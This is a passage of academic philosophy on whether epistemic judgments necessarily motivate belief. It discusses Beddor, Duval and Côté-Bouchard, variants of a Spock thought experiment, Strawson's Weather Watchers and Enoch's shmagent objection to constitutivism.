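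The main difficulty with Mitova's view is that it seems to make belief voluntary. If an epistemic judgment motivates belief the way a desire motivates an action, a person must be able to come to believe something by intending to. But nobody can simply decide to believe that this sentence is in Japanese. Most philosophers think that people have little or no direct control over what they believe, and Bernard Williams argued that believing at will is conceptually impossible.

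Mitova answers that actions aren't voluntary in an unconstrained sense either, since we act for reasons just as we believe for reasons. Boult and Köhler accept that beliefs respond to reasons, but deny that this makes them strictly motivated. Fear also responds to reasons. A man who learns that the snake in his garden is made of rubber stops being afraid, but not by intending to. Mitova also points out that people have indirect control over their beliefs, for instance by choosing how carefully they attend to the evidence, but attending to evidence is an act of inquiry. If epistemic judgments motivated only such acts, they would not motivate belief directly, as Mitova claims they do.

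Boult and Köhler regard this as a disadvantage that internalism about moral judgment doesn't have, but not as a refutation, because some philosophers defend voluntary belief. Everyone accepts that people can intend to give money to charity, so an internalist about morality can state her view without first defending an unpopular theory of action.

### Dispositions and epistemic akrasia

In his 2016 doctoral thesis, Beddor described the connection in terms of dispositions. If a psychologically normal person sincerely judges that she is epistemically obliged to believe something, she will typically be at least somewhat disposed to believe it. This doesn't require her to form any intention. Boult and Köhler turn this claim into an internalist thesis by making the connection necessary.

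Beddor later supports the connection with the example of Ari, who says belief in God is epistemically irrational and adds that she is a committed believer. He expects most people to find this puzzling, and perhaps to doubt she means what she says about irrationality. But Ari may be less puzzling than he suggests. Some religious people say faith doesn't depend on evidence, and Ari may think her belief fails an epistemic standard that she has no reason to meet. She would then resemble the version of Patrick who agrees that he has a moral obligation but denies that it gives him a reason to act.

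The other kind of exception is epistemic akrasia, the counterpart of weakness of will, in which a person's beliefs go against her own judgment about what she ought to believe. Beddor describes a parent whose child has been arrested. The parent is convinced that, given the evidence, she ought to believe her child is guilty, but she can't bring herself to believe it. Beddor thinks this may be irrational but is psychologically possible.

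One might ask whether the parent really makes the judgment. If she is convinced that the evidence shows her child did it, she seems to believe that he did it, and her refusal to say so may just be loyalty. This is less of a problem for akrasia about action, because thinking that one ought to get up is clearly different from getting up. But the parent could accept that anyone with her evidence ought to think the child guilty and still expect an innocent explanation to turn up. If she plans for his return and is astonished when he confesses, it is hard to say that she believed he was guilty all along.

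Even so, she isn't a counterexample to Beddor's claim. She may be disposed to believe that her child is guilty while love or fear keeps her from believing it. If she avoids reading the police report because she is afraid it will convince her, that is some evidence of the disposition. A counterexample would be someone who calmly agrees that she ought to believe something but has no tendency to believe it, as one version of the Spock case requires.

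Boult and Köhler consider the dispositional view the most promising of the three, but complain that it explains very little. On this view, people who judge that they ought to believe something usually believe it because the judgment disposes them to. This is like explaining how a sleeping pill works by saying that it disposes people to sleep. A better account would distinguish this disposition from mere causes, such as the reminder that makes someone shake, without treating belief as voluntary. It would also show what the disposition has in common with the way moral judgments motivate action, if both are supposed to show how normative judgments work in general.

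One might try to model the disposition on planning. A plan to visit Rome shapes a person's later intentions, such as to book a flight, and an epistemic judgment might shape her beliefs in a similar way. Boult and Köhler think this leads to a dilemma. If the judgment works just as a plan does, it strictly motivates belief, and the problem about voluntary belief returns. If it works in some other way, comparing it to a plan doesn't help us understand it.

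### Explaining the connection by inference

In *The Motivation Problem of Epistemic Expressivists*, Duval and Côté-Bouchard (2023) argue that the connection doesn't require any special kind of motivation. If epistemic judgments are ordinary beliefs, they can cause other beliefs by inference. Someone who believes that it is cold and wet will, in the right conditions, come to believe that it is cold. Poirot might likewise start by believing that he has enough evidence to believe the butler is guilty, infer that he ought to believe it, and then conclude that the butler is guilty. He doesn't have to want to believe this or decide to believe it.

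The two inferences aren't equally secure. If it is cold and wet, it must be cold. But Poirot may be right that he ought to believe the butler is guilty even if the butler is innocent, because a clever murderer could have planted the evidence. The inference is still natural for him, since he takes the evidence he ought to follow to be a good guide to what happened. As Duval and Côté-Bouchard point out, people don't reason this way about each other. If Hastings saw the butler in another town that night and hasn't told anyone, he can think that Poirot ought to believe the butler is guilty, given Poirot's evidence, while being sure that the butler is innocent.

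This explanation is better than the bare claim about dispositions, because everyone already accepts that people make inferences. It can also account for the parent, who fails to draw a conclusion that follows naturally from her beliefs, as often happens when the conclusion is painful.

This doesn't settle whether the connection is necessary, however. Duval and Côté-Bouchard leave open whether a person must be disposed to make this inference to understand what it means to say that someone "ought to believe" something. If she must, epistemic judgment is necessarily connected to belief, but no desire is involved. If not, someone could understand the judgment and never draw the conclusion.

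Either way, epistemic judgments don't raise the conflict that Smith described in ethics, where a belief seemed to guarantee a desire. Here one belief only has to lead to another, and Humeans have always accepted that reasoning can produce beliefs. Someone can therefore hold that epistemic judgments are beliefs, that they are necessarily connected to further beliefs, and that motivation for action always requires a desire. This removes one of the main reasons for expressivism about epistemic judgments.

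### What epistemic expressivists can say

Expressivists also hold their view because they hope to explain how epistemic claims can be normative without supposing there are special normative facts about what people ought to believe. But they think epistemic judgments are at least partly desire-like, and philosophers generally assume that desire-like states motivate something. Duval and Côté-Bouchard therefore challenge them to say what epistemic judgments motivate.

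On Allan Gibbard's theory, a person who says that Mary knows it is raining expresses a plan to rely on Mary's judgment about the rain. On Michael Ridge's theory, the speaker has a desire-like endorsement of certain procedures for deciding what to believe, and believes that Mary's judgment came from those procedures or sufficiently similar ones. Both theories face the problem about voluntary belief if these plans and endorsements are supposed to produce beliefs the way ordinary plans produce actions.

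Gibbard's theory also has trouble with some ordinary judgments. Beddor imagines a teacher who marks a maths quiz and judges that a pupil knows the answer. She doesn't plan to rely on the pupil, because she is better at maths. Gibbard can reply that she plans to rely on him in an imagined situation where she knows less. But suppose she thinks that people should always work out mathematical proofs for themselves. Then she doesn't plan to rely on him even in that situation, but she can still coherently judge that he knows the answer.

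An expressivist could say instead that epistemic judgments motivate feelings. Gibbard describes an "Oops" response, which Duval and Côté-Bouchard illustrate with Michael, who thinks he ought to believe what most life scientists say about COVID-19 vaccines. He learns that most of them consider a certain vaccine safe. When a friend asks him whether it is safe, he sincerely says no, and then feels that he has made a mistake. Many people would feel this, but if the feeling is only a general sense of error, it can't lead Michael to the right belief about the vaccine. If it is a sense that he has made a mistake about this vaccine in particular, and it guides him to a new belief about the vaccine, Duval and Côté-Bouchard think the feeling is a belief or includes one.

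Duval and Côté-Bouchard think expressivists would do best to say that epistemic judgments motivate people to speak. Someone who accepts a standard for good reasoning will tend to state it, criticise arguments that violate it and praise arguments that meet it. People in many cultures do this, and a person can intend to speak. But a general desire to correct people we disagree with would explain the same behaviour. If Michael's argument assumes that the morning was dry and Julie remembers that it rained, she may well tell him so, although her belief about the rain isn't an epistemic judgment. Duval and Côté-Bouchard don't know whether expressivists can answer this objection. The behaviour seems weak evidence for expressivism, because even someone who thinks epistemic judgments are ordinary beliefs will expect people to need some further motive for announcing them.

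### Beddor's account of approval

In a more ambitious answer to Boult and Köhler, Beddor argues that moral, prudential and epistemic judgments each consist of a different kind of approval. He describes a rich businesswoman who reads Singer's argument and admits that she ought to give away much of her fortune, but wants to buy a jet. She morally approves of giving the money away but prudentially disapproves of it. We might likewise epistemically approve of a scholar's tireless research while morally disapproving of his neglect of his family.

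According to Beddor, one way to distinguish these kinds of approval is by the desires behind them. Moral approval might be a tendency to approve of something overall out of a desire for fairness and people's wellbeing, while epistemic approval might be a similar tendency that comes from a desire to attain truth and avoid error.

He then suggests two ways epistemic approval could lead to belief. First, it could direct attention. Someone who wants to ski in Chamonix will tend to think about the wide runs and the views of the Alps. Similarly, if Poirot approves of believing that the butler is guilty, he will tend to think about the evidence for the butler's guilt, which will dispose him to believe it. Second, approval could close the question. Michael Bratman observed that a person who intends to spend the afternoon in the library stops seriously considering the cinema. If approval resembles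 intention in this respect, Poirot will stop seriously considering other suspects, which will make him more likely to form the belief and keep it.

Neither process requires Poirot to believe at will. Beddor also explains why a bribe wouldn't work the way these processes do. If someone offers a woman a million dollars to believe that she is Julius Caesar, thinking about the money won't convince her, because people can believe something only for reasons they take to be evidence.

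This answers the complaint that nobody has said how a desire-like state could produce a belief. But it is less clear that Beddor has found the rational connection Boult and Köhler were looking for. A detective who thinks mainly about the evidence against the butler and stops considering other suspects may become more confident without becoming more likely to be right. Someone who wanted the truth would also want to consider the evidence in the butler's favour. Explaining the belief by inference avoids this problem, because Poirot then bases it on his own assessment of all the evidence.

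Beddor replies to a related worry, that the evidence alone explains the belief and approval adds nothing to the explanation. He says that Poirot might not have paid attention to his evidence, or might not have seen what it supported. This is true of many people, but someone who has just judged that the evidence requires a certain belief has usually been paying attention to it, and the arrested child's parent may have thought about little else.

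If epistemic approval must come from a desire for truth, then someone without that desire makes no epistemic judgments, however well she assesses evidence. Beddor could avoid this consequence by saying that in normal people epistemic approval comes from a desire for truth, just as he suggests that their moral approval comes from a desire for fairness. This connection would then allow exceptions, as weaker forms of internalism about morality do.

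### From missing motivation to missing normativity

According to Boult and Köhler, Allan Hazlett argues that epistemic judgments are not normative, because they don't necessarily motivate. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. Normative judgments necessarily motivate.
2. Epistemic judgments do not necessarily motivate.
3. So epistemic judgments are not normative.

If the conclusion is true, "you ought to believe this" might be more like "you ought to start with the outside fork". A guest can know that etiquette requires this and have no inclination to do it. Beddor also uses this example, and concludes that "ought" doesn't always express a genuinely normative judgment. He seems to agree with Hazlett about step 1 but disagree about step 2, since he thinks people are disposed to believe what they judge they ought to believe.

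If Hazlett were right, philosophers would have to reconsider much of what they say about what people are permitted to assert, what they are obliged to believe, and when they deserve blame for a belief. Beddor gives the example of a man who maintains that the earth is flat and ignores or explains away the evidence against it. We seem to blame him, which is some reason to think that epistemic judgments are normative. Boult has proposed that such blame consists in no longer trusting the person about certain subjects. But we also stop trusting a thermometer when it gives wrong readings, and we don't blame it, so it is uncertain how much the example shows.

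Step 2 is plausible if motivation means motivation to act, because none of the proposed connections with action seems necessary. It is less plausible if a tendency to believe counts as motivation, and it is hard to see why it shouldn't count here. These judgments are about belief, so we would expect a person who accepts one to respond by believing something.

Step 1 is even more doubtful. It extends simple internalism from morality to every normative judgment, and anyone who thinks amoralists are possible will reject it. An externalist thinks "you ought to keep your promise" is normative even when the person who accepts it is unmoved, and she can say the same about "you ought to believe the evidence". Smith's weaker internalism doesn't support step 1 either, since it allows an irrational person to make a normative judgment without being moved. The parent who can't believe what she thinks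 she ought to believe also seems irrational, and her judgment can still be normative.

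## The Spock case: sound epistemic judgment without caring

Someone who calmly judged that he ought to believe something, and still had no tendency to believe it, would be a better counterexample to epistemic internalism than the arrested child's parent. An obvious candidate is Mr Spock, from the TV series *Star Trek*. *Why Spock could never have evolved* (Evans, 2007) explains that Spock is half human and half Vulcan. Vulcans are aliens with far better brains than humans, and Spock reasons superbly while apparently feeling nothing.

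The philosopher Colin McGinn wrote two short essays about Spock. *Emotions* calls him "logically possible and perfectly intelligible", whereas *Emotion and Logic* calls him "either logically impossible or covertly emotional". These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the essays consider different things that Spock might lack. In *Emotions* he has ordinary desires but no feelings, while *Emotion and Logic* asks what could motivate him to reason at all. Neither essay describes someone whose judgments about evidence leave his beliefs unchanged, which is the case that matters most for epistemic internalism.

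- **Calm Spock** has no emotions.
- **Incurious Spock** has no desire for truth.
- **Unconvinced Spock** judges that he ought to believe something and has no disposition to believe it.

Suppose each Spock is on a ship with a leaking water tank. The gauge shows the level falling, there is a puddle under the tank, and an engineer has reported a crack. Each notices all this and judges that he ought to believe the tank is leaking.

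### Reasoning without feelings

Calm Spock believes that the tank is leaking and wants the crew to have water, so he sends someone to repair it. He does what an alarmed person would sensibly do, without being alarmed.

In *Emotions*, McGinn argues that emotions depend on desires but desires don't depend on emotions. A person is afraid of an animal because she wants to be safe and believes the animal is dangerous. Sharks and lobsters probably want things without feeling fear or joy. One reader objected that hope is an emotion, and that anyone who cares about something will be disappointed when it goes wrong. McGinn replied that Spock can think it would be good for things to turn out a certain way, and be disposed to help, without feeling anything about it. This seems right, since a woman who really wants to catch the early train may miss it and look up the next one without being disappointed.

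Evans's title suggests a different objection, that creatures without emotions would not have survived. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that such minds are impossible, just as the lack of animals with wheels doesn't show that bicycles are impossible.

McGinn's argument in *Emotion and Logic* is more direct.

1. Reasoning is a mental action that people do for some purpose.
2. So a person who reasons must have a motive, such as a desire for truth, pleasure in reasoning well, or a love of logic.
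3. These motives are emotions, even if mild ones.
4. So anyone who reasons has emotions.

McGinn applies this only to conscious living beings, and leaves open whether there could be an unemotional logic machine. Step 3 is the weak one, and his other essay gives us a reason to reject it. If calm Spock can want the crew to have water without feeling anything, he can just as unemotionally want to know whether the tank is leaking. So the argument shows at most that Spock needs a desire.

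In *Emotions and epistemic evaluations*, Christopher Hookway (2002) gives a better reason to doubt that calm Spock would reason well. He holds that emotions help people assess evidence. Doubt makes us look for more evidence, and an immediate sense that we have enough lets us stop. He also considers Ronald de Sousa's suggestion that emotions make some facts seem relevant, so that we can ignore the rest.

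We need this help because, as Hookway explains in *Epistemic akrasia and epistemic virtue*, inquiry depends on asking the right questions. Spock might usefully ask whether the gauge is faulty or whether someone spilled a bucket under the tank, but he shouldn't ask who painted the tank. He can't rule out the irrelevant questions by considering every possible one, because he would never finish. He also can't rely entirely on rules, since he would need further rules to tell him how to apply them. Hookway thinks good inquirers depend on a trained sensitivity, often felt as a slight anxiety that something is wrong before they can say what.

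One of his examples comes from a well-known psychology experiment. People who read a description of a woman called Linda tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone who has read about the experiment may still find the wrong answer tempting, but she also has an uneasy sense that she should think again. *The Affective Preconditions of Inquiry* defends Hookway's account, on which such responses are often more reliable than explicit reflection.

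This is convincing about human beings. It also shows that any good inquirer needs something that quickly directs her attention without deliberation, though it need not be a feeling. A smoke alarm, for example, interrupts people at the right moment without feeling anything. If calm Spock found himself going back to the gauge whenever the puddle looked too small for the leak, he would have a substitute for doubt. He is therefore coherent, but he needs such a mechanism as well as a talent for logic.

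### Evidence on subjects that don't interest us

Incurious Spock doesn't care about having true beliefs for their own sake. He can still believe that the tank is leaking, because evidence often produces beliefs in people who weren't looking for them. A train passenger who overhears two strangers discussing their aunt's hip operation will probably come to believe that the aunt had one, even though he didn't want to know.

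Inquiry is different. Hookway's *Doubt* (1998) describes it as an activity in which people collect evidence, devise experiments and decide when they have checked enough. On the Humean theory, nobody does any of this without a desire. McGinn is right to that extent. If the gauge were in another room, incurious Spock would need some motive to go and read it.

The motive need not be a desire for truth as such, though. He might want a drink. Hookway mentions someone who forms religious beliefs on grounds other than evidence but investigates what the local people believe. In that smaller investigation she can be as careful about the evidence as anyone. Similarly, incurious Spock may investigate the leak thoroughly because he needs water. He would be less likely to ask what caused the crack once someone had mended it, and he might never make a discovery whose use nobody could foresee. But he could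 be an excellent investigator of anything that affected his other aims. (A being with no aims at all would be a much stranger case.)

A harder question is whether the evidence gives Incurious Spock any reason to believe what it supports. According to epistemic instrumentalism, it is rational to follow the evidence because doing so helps us achieve our goals, such as having true beliefs. W. V. Quine compared the study of how we ought to form beliefs to engineering, with truth as the goal. But *On The Priority Of Epistemic Rationality (2010)* points out that if rationality depends on having a goal, nothing would be epistemically rational or irrational for someone who lacked that goal. On this view, Incurious Spock could assess all the evidence correctly and still be right that it gave him no reason to believe anything.

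We ordinarily think that evidence gives people reasons for belief whatever their goals are. An instrumentalist can explain this by saying that everyone has the goal of believing the truth. Thomas Kelly, who argued against instrumentalism in 2003, mainly objects to this explanation because nobody has that goal about every subject.

1. If instrumentalism is true, someone has an epistemic reason to believe a thing only if having a true belief about it would serve one of her goals.
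2. For each of us, there are many subjects on which having a true belief would serve no goal. Few people care, for instance, whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed.
3. But someone who comes across strong evidence that Russell was right-handed has a reason to believe it, even if she doesn't care.
4. So instrumentalism is false.

An instrumentalist might reply that we all have a general desire for true beliefs, including beliefs about Russell's hands. But people sometimes want to remain ignorant of a particular fact. Suppose a pregnant woman has asked not to know the baby's sex, and then sees the word "girl" in her notes. She has an excellent reason to believe she is having a girl, although she wanted not to find out.

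Another reply is that she has evidence but no reason, because "reason" implies that she would be making a mistake if she didn't respond. This has some force when she gives the subject no thought, since nobody would criticise her for failing to form an opinion about whether Russell was left-handed. But if she saw a film of him writing with his right hand and concluded that he was left-handed, we would criticise her, and her lack of interest would be no defence. Indifference may excuse her from having an opinion, but it doesn't make every opinion equally reasonable. Adam Leite has also criticised Kelly's argument, and Kelly lists a reply to him in *Online Papers*.

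If Kelly is right, we need another explanation of why incurious Spock ought to follow the evidence. Perhaps he ought to because true beliefs are useful to his community, even if he doesn't want them. Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, argues that this can't explain what an isolated person ought to believe. If Spock were alone on a deserted planet, a pool of water would still be evidence that the planet had water. Gélineau proposes instead that some epistemic norms depend on the value of truth, while others depend only on whether a person's ways of forming beliefs are working properly. The second kind fits incurious Spock well. A man's digestion can be good or bad whether or not he is interested in food, and his way of forming beliefs may be good or bad in a similar sense. A sceptic could still ask why Spock should care whether it works properly, but it can work properly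 even if he doesn't care.

### Judging without believing

Unconvinced Spock also judges that he ought to believe the tank is leaking. But when the captain asks him whether it is leaking, he says he has no opinion.

We can test whether this is coherent by returning to the parent of the arrested child. Hookway examines a similar case, in which a mother believes her son is innocent while accepting that the evidence shows he is guilty. She wants to protect the family's reputation, and thinks the best way is to defend him if he is innocent and disown him if he is guilty. If she thinks carefully about what it is rational to believe, she may disown him. But then it is hard to see in what sense she believes he is innocent. If she defends him instead, we may wonder whether she really accepts what the evidence shows. Hookway assumes that saying something sincerely isn't enough to make it one's belief,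 so her words alone can't settle either question.

Hookway answers by looking at how she reasons and feels as well as what she does. "Is he guilty?" and "Does the evidence favour his guilt?" are different questions, and she may go back and forth between her answers. If she finally defends him, she may feel anxious or ashamed, which suggests that she still accepts what the evidence shows. So he thinks a person can consciously believe something while judging that she ought not to.

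Unconvinced Spock is harder to understand. If he starts rationing water and isn't surprised when the tank runs dry, he seems to believe that it was leaking, whatever he says. If he plans as though there will be plenty of water, it is doubtful that he ever judged that he ought to believe there was a leak. Anxiety like the mother's would help show that he did, but Spock may also be calm. He might still show in other ways that he makes the judgment, such as by correcting a colleague who misread the gauge or explaining why it would be irrational to deny the leak.

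We would also want to know what stops him from believing it. Hookway lists several things that can prevent a judgment from changing someone's beliefs, including habit, laziness, brain damage and emotional attachment. A gambler who knows that each spin of a roulette wheel is independent may still find it obvious that black must come up after a run of reds. But unconvinced Spock isn't clinging to a contrary belief or struggling with a tempting mistake. If he is healthy and attentive, nothing seems to prevent his judgment from leading to the belief.

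Unconvinced Spock might have an unusual brain injury that affects only his beliefs about water tanks. This would be bizarre but seems possible. His condition probably could not extend to all his beliefs, however. To judge that he ought to believe the tank is leaking, he must already believe that the gauge shows the level falling, that there is a puddle, and that these are signs of a leak. Presumably evidence convinced him of these things. If evidence never convinced him of anything, he would have no basis for judging what to believe. Hookway adds that it would make little sense to say that someone had beliefs at all if those beliefs never matched his view of what it was rational to believe.

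### How Spock differs from the amoralist

Calm Spock is not a counterpart of the amoralist, because he may be motivated by every judgment he makes. An amoralist, though, can have strong feelings that don't motivate her. The other two Spocks are closer parallels.

| Agent | What is missing | What would supply it, if the Humean theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| Amoralist | A motive to do what she judges right | A desire |
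| Incurious Spock, when he ought to inquire | A motive to look for evidence | A desire for truth, or for something else that depends on the answer |
| Unconvinced Spock | A tendency to believe what he judges he ought to believe | An inference |

Suppose incurious Spock judges that he ought to look behind the tank before blaming the engineer for the crack. He doesn't care who was responsible, so he doesn't look. Looking behind the tank is an action, and a Humean can explain Spock's failure to look exactly as an externalist explains why an amoralist doesn't give to charity. So the parallel between ethics and epistemology holds when the epistemic judgment is about inquiry.

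On the Humean theory, the amoralist needs a desire as well as a moral judgment to be motivated, so a missing desire can explain why he isn't. The same explanation fails for unconvinced Spock if Duval and Côté-Bouchard are right about inference, because he only has to infer "the tank is leaking" from "my evidence shows I ought to believe the tank is leaking".

This difference affects what we can infer from someone's intelligence. An amoralist can draw every conclusion that follows from her moral judgments and still not be motivated to act on them, whereas Unconvinced Spock has failed to draw a conclusion that most children would draw. The more often he failed in this way, the less intelligent we would think he was, however well he talked about evidence. Anti-Humeans will see less of a contrast, but even they need to explain how a belief produces an action and not just another belief.

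Internalists might say that unconvinced Spock is only reporting a standard, as Hare said of the amoralist. A judge who has excluded an illegal confession may tell the jury that the evidence requires them to find the defendant not guilty, while being privately certain that he did it. She is telling them what the rules of the court require, not what she thinks happened. If Spock means something like this, it isn't puzzling that he has no opinion. But then he hasn't made the kind of epistemic judgment that internalists have in mind.

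The amoralist and incurious Spock also differ in how we can criticise their indifference. We can say that the amoralist morally ought to care about others. This won't move her, but *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* maintains that it is coherent to have a moral reason to be moral. It is much less clear what a purely epistemic reason to want true beliefs would be. If Spock asks why he should want them, the natural answers, that he will otherwise go thirsty or endanger the crew, are practical and moral reasons. So he may have made no epistemic mistake in not wanting the truth for its own sake.

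### Whether to follow the epistemic facts

Unconvinced Spock might defend himself by saying that he accepts the facts about what he ought to believe but hasn't decided what to do about them. Clarke-Doane's argument in *Epistemic Non-Factualism and Methodology* would help him. It extends G. E. Moore's "open question" argument, which relies on the thought that someone can know all the natural facts about an act and still wonder whether it is good. Clarke-Doane thinks a similar question remains open even after we know what is good, or what we ought to believe.

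Suppose that Spock has three independent signs that the tank is leaking, and that he epistemically ought to believe it is. We can define a rival standard, "ought*", that requires five signs. Spock ought to believe that the tank is leaking, but it isn't the case that he ought* to. He still has to decide which standard to follow. He ought to follow "ought", but he also ought* to follow "ought*", so neither settles the choice. Asking what he ought to do all things considered doesn't settle it either, because someone could invent a rival to that notion too. Clarke-Doane concludes that the question of what to believe is not a question of fact. He doesn't think that every answer is equally good, but he thinks we settle such questions by practical reasoning and not by discovering further facts.

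Clarke-Doane also considers what would follow if philosophers discovered that knowledge requires some special connection between a belief and the facts. A reliably true belief might lack that connection and so not count as knowledge. He thinks that someone who wanted the truth could reasonably keep the belief, and that giving it up because it lacked the connection would be like giving it up because it wasn't polite. This is a good point about standards that people have merely inherited, since a person could agree with everyone else about what "knowledge" means and still sensibly decide not to aim for it.

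The argument helps less with the unconvinced Spock. If he follows "ought*", he thinks he should wait for more signs before believing there is a leak, so his lack of belief matches his own policy. He is more cautious than other people, but his policy still affects him. An internalist can say that the judgment connected to belief was always the one that expresses his policy, and that his agreement about "ought" is more like knowledge of etiquette. Clarke-Doane himself says it would be bewildering if an epistemologist told us what evidential support was and then told us not to worry about believing what the evidence supports.

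Clarke-Doane intends his argument to apply to moral facts as well, so an amoralist could use it. She could agree that she morally ought to give to famine relief and say that this leaves open whether to do it. That question can stay open for her even when she has nothing more to learn about the famine or her duty. Spock can ask how much evidence he should require, but once he has concluded that the tank is leaking, he already believes it and has no further decision to make.

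## What motivation a capable agent must have

Incurious Spock needs some motive, such as thirst, before he will go and read the gauge. The amoralist has plenty of motives, but none that depend on what she judges right. If both of them can be highly intelligent, we can ask how little motivation someone could have and still be a capable agent, meaning one who is good at working out what to do and at doing it. Three answers are easy to confuse:

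1. A capable agent must have some motivation.
2. A capable agent must have motives that match her evaluations, so that she is at least somewhat motivated to do what she judges she has most reason to do.
3. A capable agent must have moral motives, such as a concern for other people or a desire to do what is right.

An agent can be motivated without having motives that match its evaluations. The statistician concludes that she ought to stop smoking and has no inclination to, but she still wants plenty of other things. Motives that match an agent's evaluations also needn't be moral. A swindler who thinks he has most reason to enrich himself, and sets about it, is motivated as he thinks he should be. A person can also have a moral motive that doesn't match her evaluations, like a soldier who lets a prisoner go out of pity while believing that she has most reason to shoot him. So an argument that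 every intelligent agent must want something doesn't by itself support the hope that an intelligent agent would be good.

### Minds that do nothing

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined creatures called the Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the ground and take a great interest in the weather. They see clouds gather, expect rain, hope for sun and feel disappointed when it doesn't appear. But they never act and have no disposition to act, unlike a paralysed man who would reach for his umbrella if his arms worked. If such creatures are possible, a mind can have beliefs, feelings and even hopes without any motivation to act.

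Functionalists, who define mental states by their typical causes and effects, can object that the Weather Watchers have no beliefs.

1. A belief is partly defined by its role in action. Someone who believes it will rain is disposed to take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry.
2. The Weather Watchers have no dispositions to act.
3. So they have no beliefs.

Strawson stipulates the second step, so the dispute is about the first. The first has some appeal because, without any behaviour, it is hard to say what makes a Weather Watcher's state a belief that rain is coming rather than a daydream about rain. *The Guise of the Good* (Velleman 1992) distinguishes the two without mentioning action. Someone who fantasises about something also regards it as true, in a way, but she does so because it excites or consoles her, whereas someone who believes it accepts it when the evidence favours it and is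 disposed to give it up when the evidence changes. On this account, a Weather Watcher who stops expecting rain when the sky clears, even if he was enjoying the prospect, would have had a belief.

This answers only part of the objection. Velleman deliberately takes no position on what it is to regard something as true, and he mentions that a behaviourist would define it as a disposition to behave appropriately. But a functionalist doesn't have to give action such a privileged role. Owens (2014), for example, explains the mind in terms of dispositions to act, think and feel. The Weather Watchers have the dispositions to think and feel. If a creature draws conclusions from the thought that rain is coming, and is surprised when none falls, it seems arbitrary to deny that the creature believes anything just because it will never pick up an umbrella.

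The Weather Watchers are harder to imagine if they must also be intelligent. Suppose one of them wonders whether an east wind means rain and tries to remember what happened last time. If he is inquiring, then on the Humean theory he has some motivation. If his thoughts just come to him, he may be well informed, but he can't investigate anything. Either way, he isn't a counterexample to the claim that a capable agent must have some motivation. That claim is close to true by definition, and a wish to forecast the weather would satisfy it.

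Strawson defines a "mental being" as one that is capable of experience, so he can count the Weather Watchers as having minds. The definition also excludes some beings that behave very capably. He describes a simple machine that lets round pieces drop only through a round hole and square pieces only through a square one. We call sorting circles from squares a mental ability when people do it, but few of us would say that this machine has a mind. Strawson thinks the same is true of any machine without experience, including one that plays chess. Such a machine would make no moral judgments, so it couldn't be an amoralist, however sensibly it talked about right and wrong. He admits that he is stating an intuition, not arguing for it, and other philosophers see no sharp line between a sorting machine and a human being. But the example is a useful warning that a being might behave capably without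 making sincere judgments.

### Aims that come with being an agent

Constitutivists hope to show that an agent needs more than some motive or other. They hold that certain aims or standards are part of what it is to act, so every agent is subject to them. David Enoch, whose chapter in *New Waves in Metaethics* criticises the view, explains its appeal with the example of building a house. If a builder asks why her house should protect people from the weather, we can tell her that otherwise she isn't building a house. Christine Korsgaard similarly argues that someone who didn't care about Kant's hypothetical and categorical imperatives wouldn't be performing actions. Roughly, these imperatives require a person to take the means to her ends and to act only on principles she could will everyone to follow. Velleman thinks action aims instead at self-understanding, so a person acts only if she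 is partly motivated to do what makes sense to her.

Velleman doesn't think an agent's motives must match her evaluations. In *The Guise of the Good*, he denies that people have to see anything good in what they do. He describes a man whose disappointment has left him so despairing that every attempt to improve things seems absurd. The man keeps his shades drawn, refuses invitations and smashes crockery. He isn't trying to feel better. If smashing things seemed a good thing to do, even just for someone in despair, he would avoid it. Velleman thinks the man is still acting for a reason, because doing something worthless makes sense in light of his despair.

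Many philosophers would reply that the man must see something good in smashing plates, or he wouldn't do it. Elizabeth Anscombe made the same point about Milton's Satan, who cries "Evil be thou my Good". She suggested he might value the liberty of refusing to submit. Velleman objects that a Satan who pursues liberty because it is good still loves the good, which makes him "a rather sappy Satan".

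Velleman supports this by comparing desire with belief. Nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", because belief aims at truth and the proposition is obviously false. But people in self-destructive moods want things they think of as bad, which would be impossible if desire aimed at the good in the same way. He concludes that desire aims only at what seems attainable.

The despairing man is a convincing example of someone whose motives go against his view of what is good. But they still match one of his evaluations, since he judges that smashing things makes sense. Velleman accepts this, and says that nobody can act for reasons without caring about what makes sense. So his account supports a limited version of the claim that an agent's motives must match her evaluations, on which she must be moved by her view of what it makes sense for her to do. She can meet this requirement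 and still be silly, self-destructive or satanic.

### The shmagent

In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), Enoch asks what happens if someone doesn't care whether she counts as an agent. She might be happy to be a "shmagent", which is as similar to an agent as possible but lacks the aim that agency is supposed to require. In *New Waves in Metaethics*, he compares her to someone who moves chess pieces because she likes how they look. If we tell her that a move breaks the rules and that she won't be playing chess if she makes it, she can reasonably say "So what?"

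Velleman replies that we already care about making sense of ourselves and can't stop. Enoch answers that caring about something doesn't show that one ought to care about it, even if one can't help it. He describes himself as a grudging patriot. He thinks patriotism is morally unjustified, but the national anthem and the success of a local sports team still move him. He has tried to stop caring and failed. If he asks why he should care, telling him that he does care doesn't answer his question.

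Velleman also argues that the question "Why should I care about making sense?" is incomplete unless the speaker takes some aim for granted, just as "How can I play well?" is incomplete until we know which game the speaker means. Enoch points out that we notice at once that something is missing from the question about playing well, but the question about making sense seems perfectly intelligible. He thinks this is good evidence that it is intelligible, and that Velleman's theory would have to explain a great deal to outweigh that evidence.

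Enoch seems right about this, but his argument is mainly about what reasons agents have. He grants, for the sake of argument, that action has a constitutive aim. Perhaps every agent is stuck with a desire to make sense of herself, as Enoch is stuck with his patriotism, but has no reason to satisfy it. A constitutivist could then be right that every agent must have this desire, even if he is wrong that it gives her reasons to act.

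Another of Enoch's examples casts more doubt on the claim about motivation. When he plays chess with his daughter, he obeys the rules but doesn't care who wins, and he may let her win. If wanting to win were essential to playing chess, he wouldn't be playing it, which is hard to accept. Even if we reserved the term "playing chess" for people who want to win, he would still be doing something very similar. Similarly, suppose a woman carries out complicated plans but doesn't care whether her behaviour makes sense to her. Velleman may say that she only behaves and doesn't act, but even if we use "act" in his sense, we can still ask whether she could do everything an agent can.

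To show that a capable agent needs a particular aim, a constitutivist has to find something that a shmagent would do badly. This seems possible for the hypothetical imperative, because a creature that was never moved to take the means to its ends would achieve very little. A lack of interest in self-understanding might make someone's plans less stable, but it is less clear that it would stop her from achieving things. It is hardest to see what a person who ignored the categorical imperative would be unable to do, apart from behaving morally. Korsgaard is fairly confident that morality follows from the nature of agency, but according to Enoch, Velleman is much more pessimistic.

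### What natural selection might have favoured

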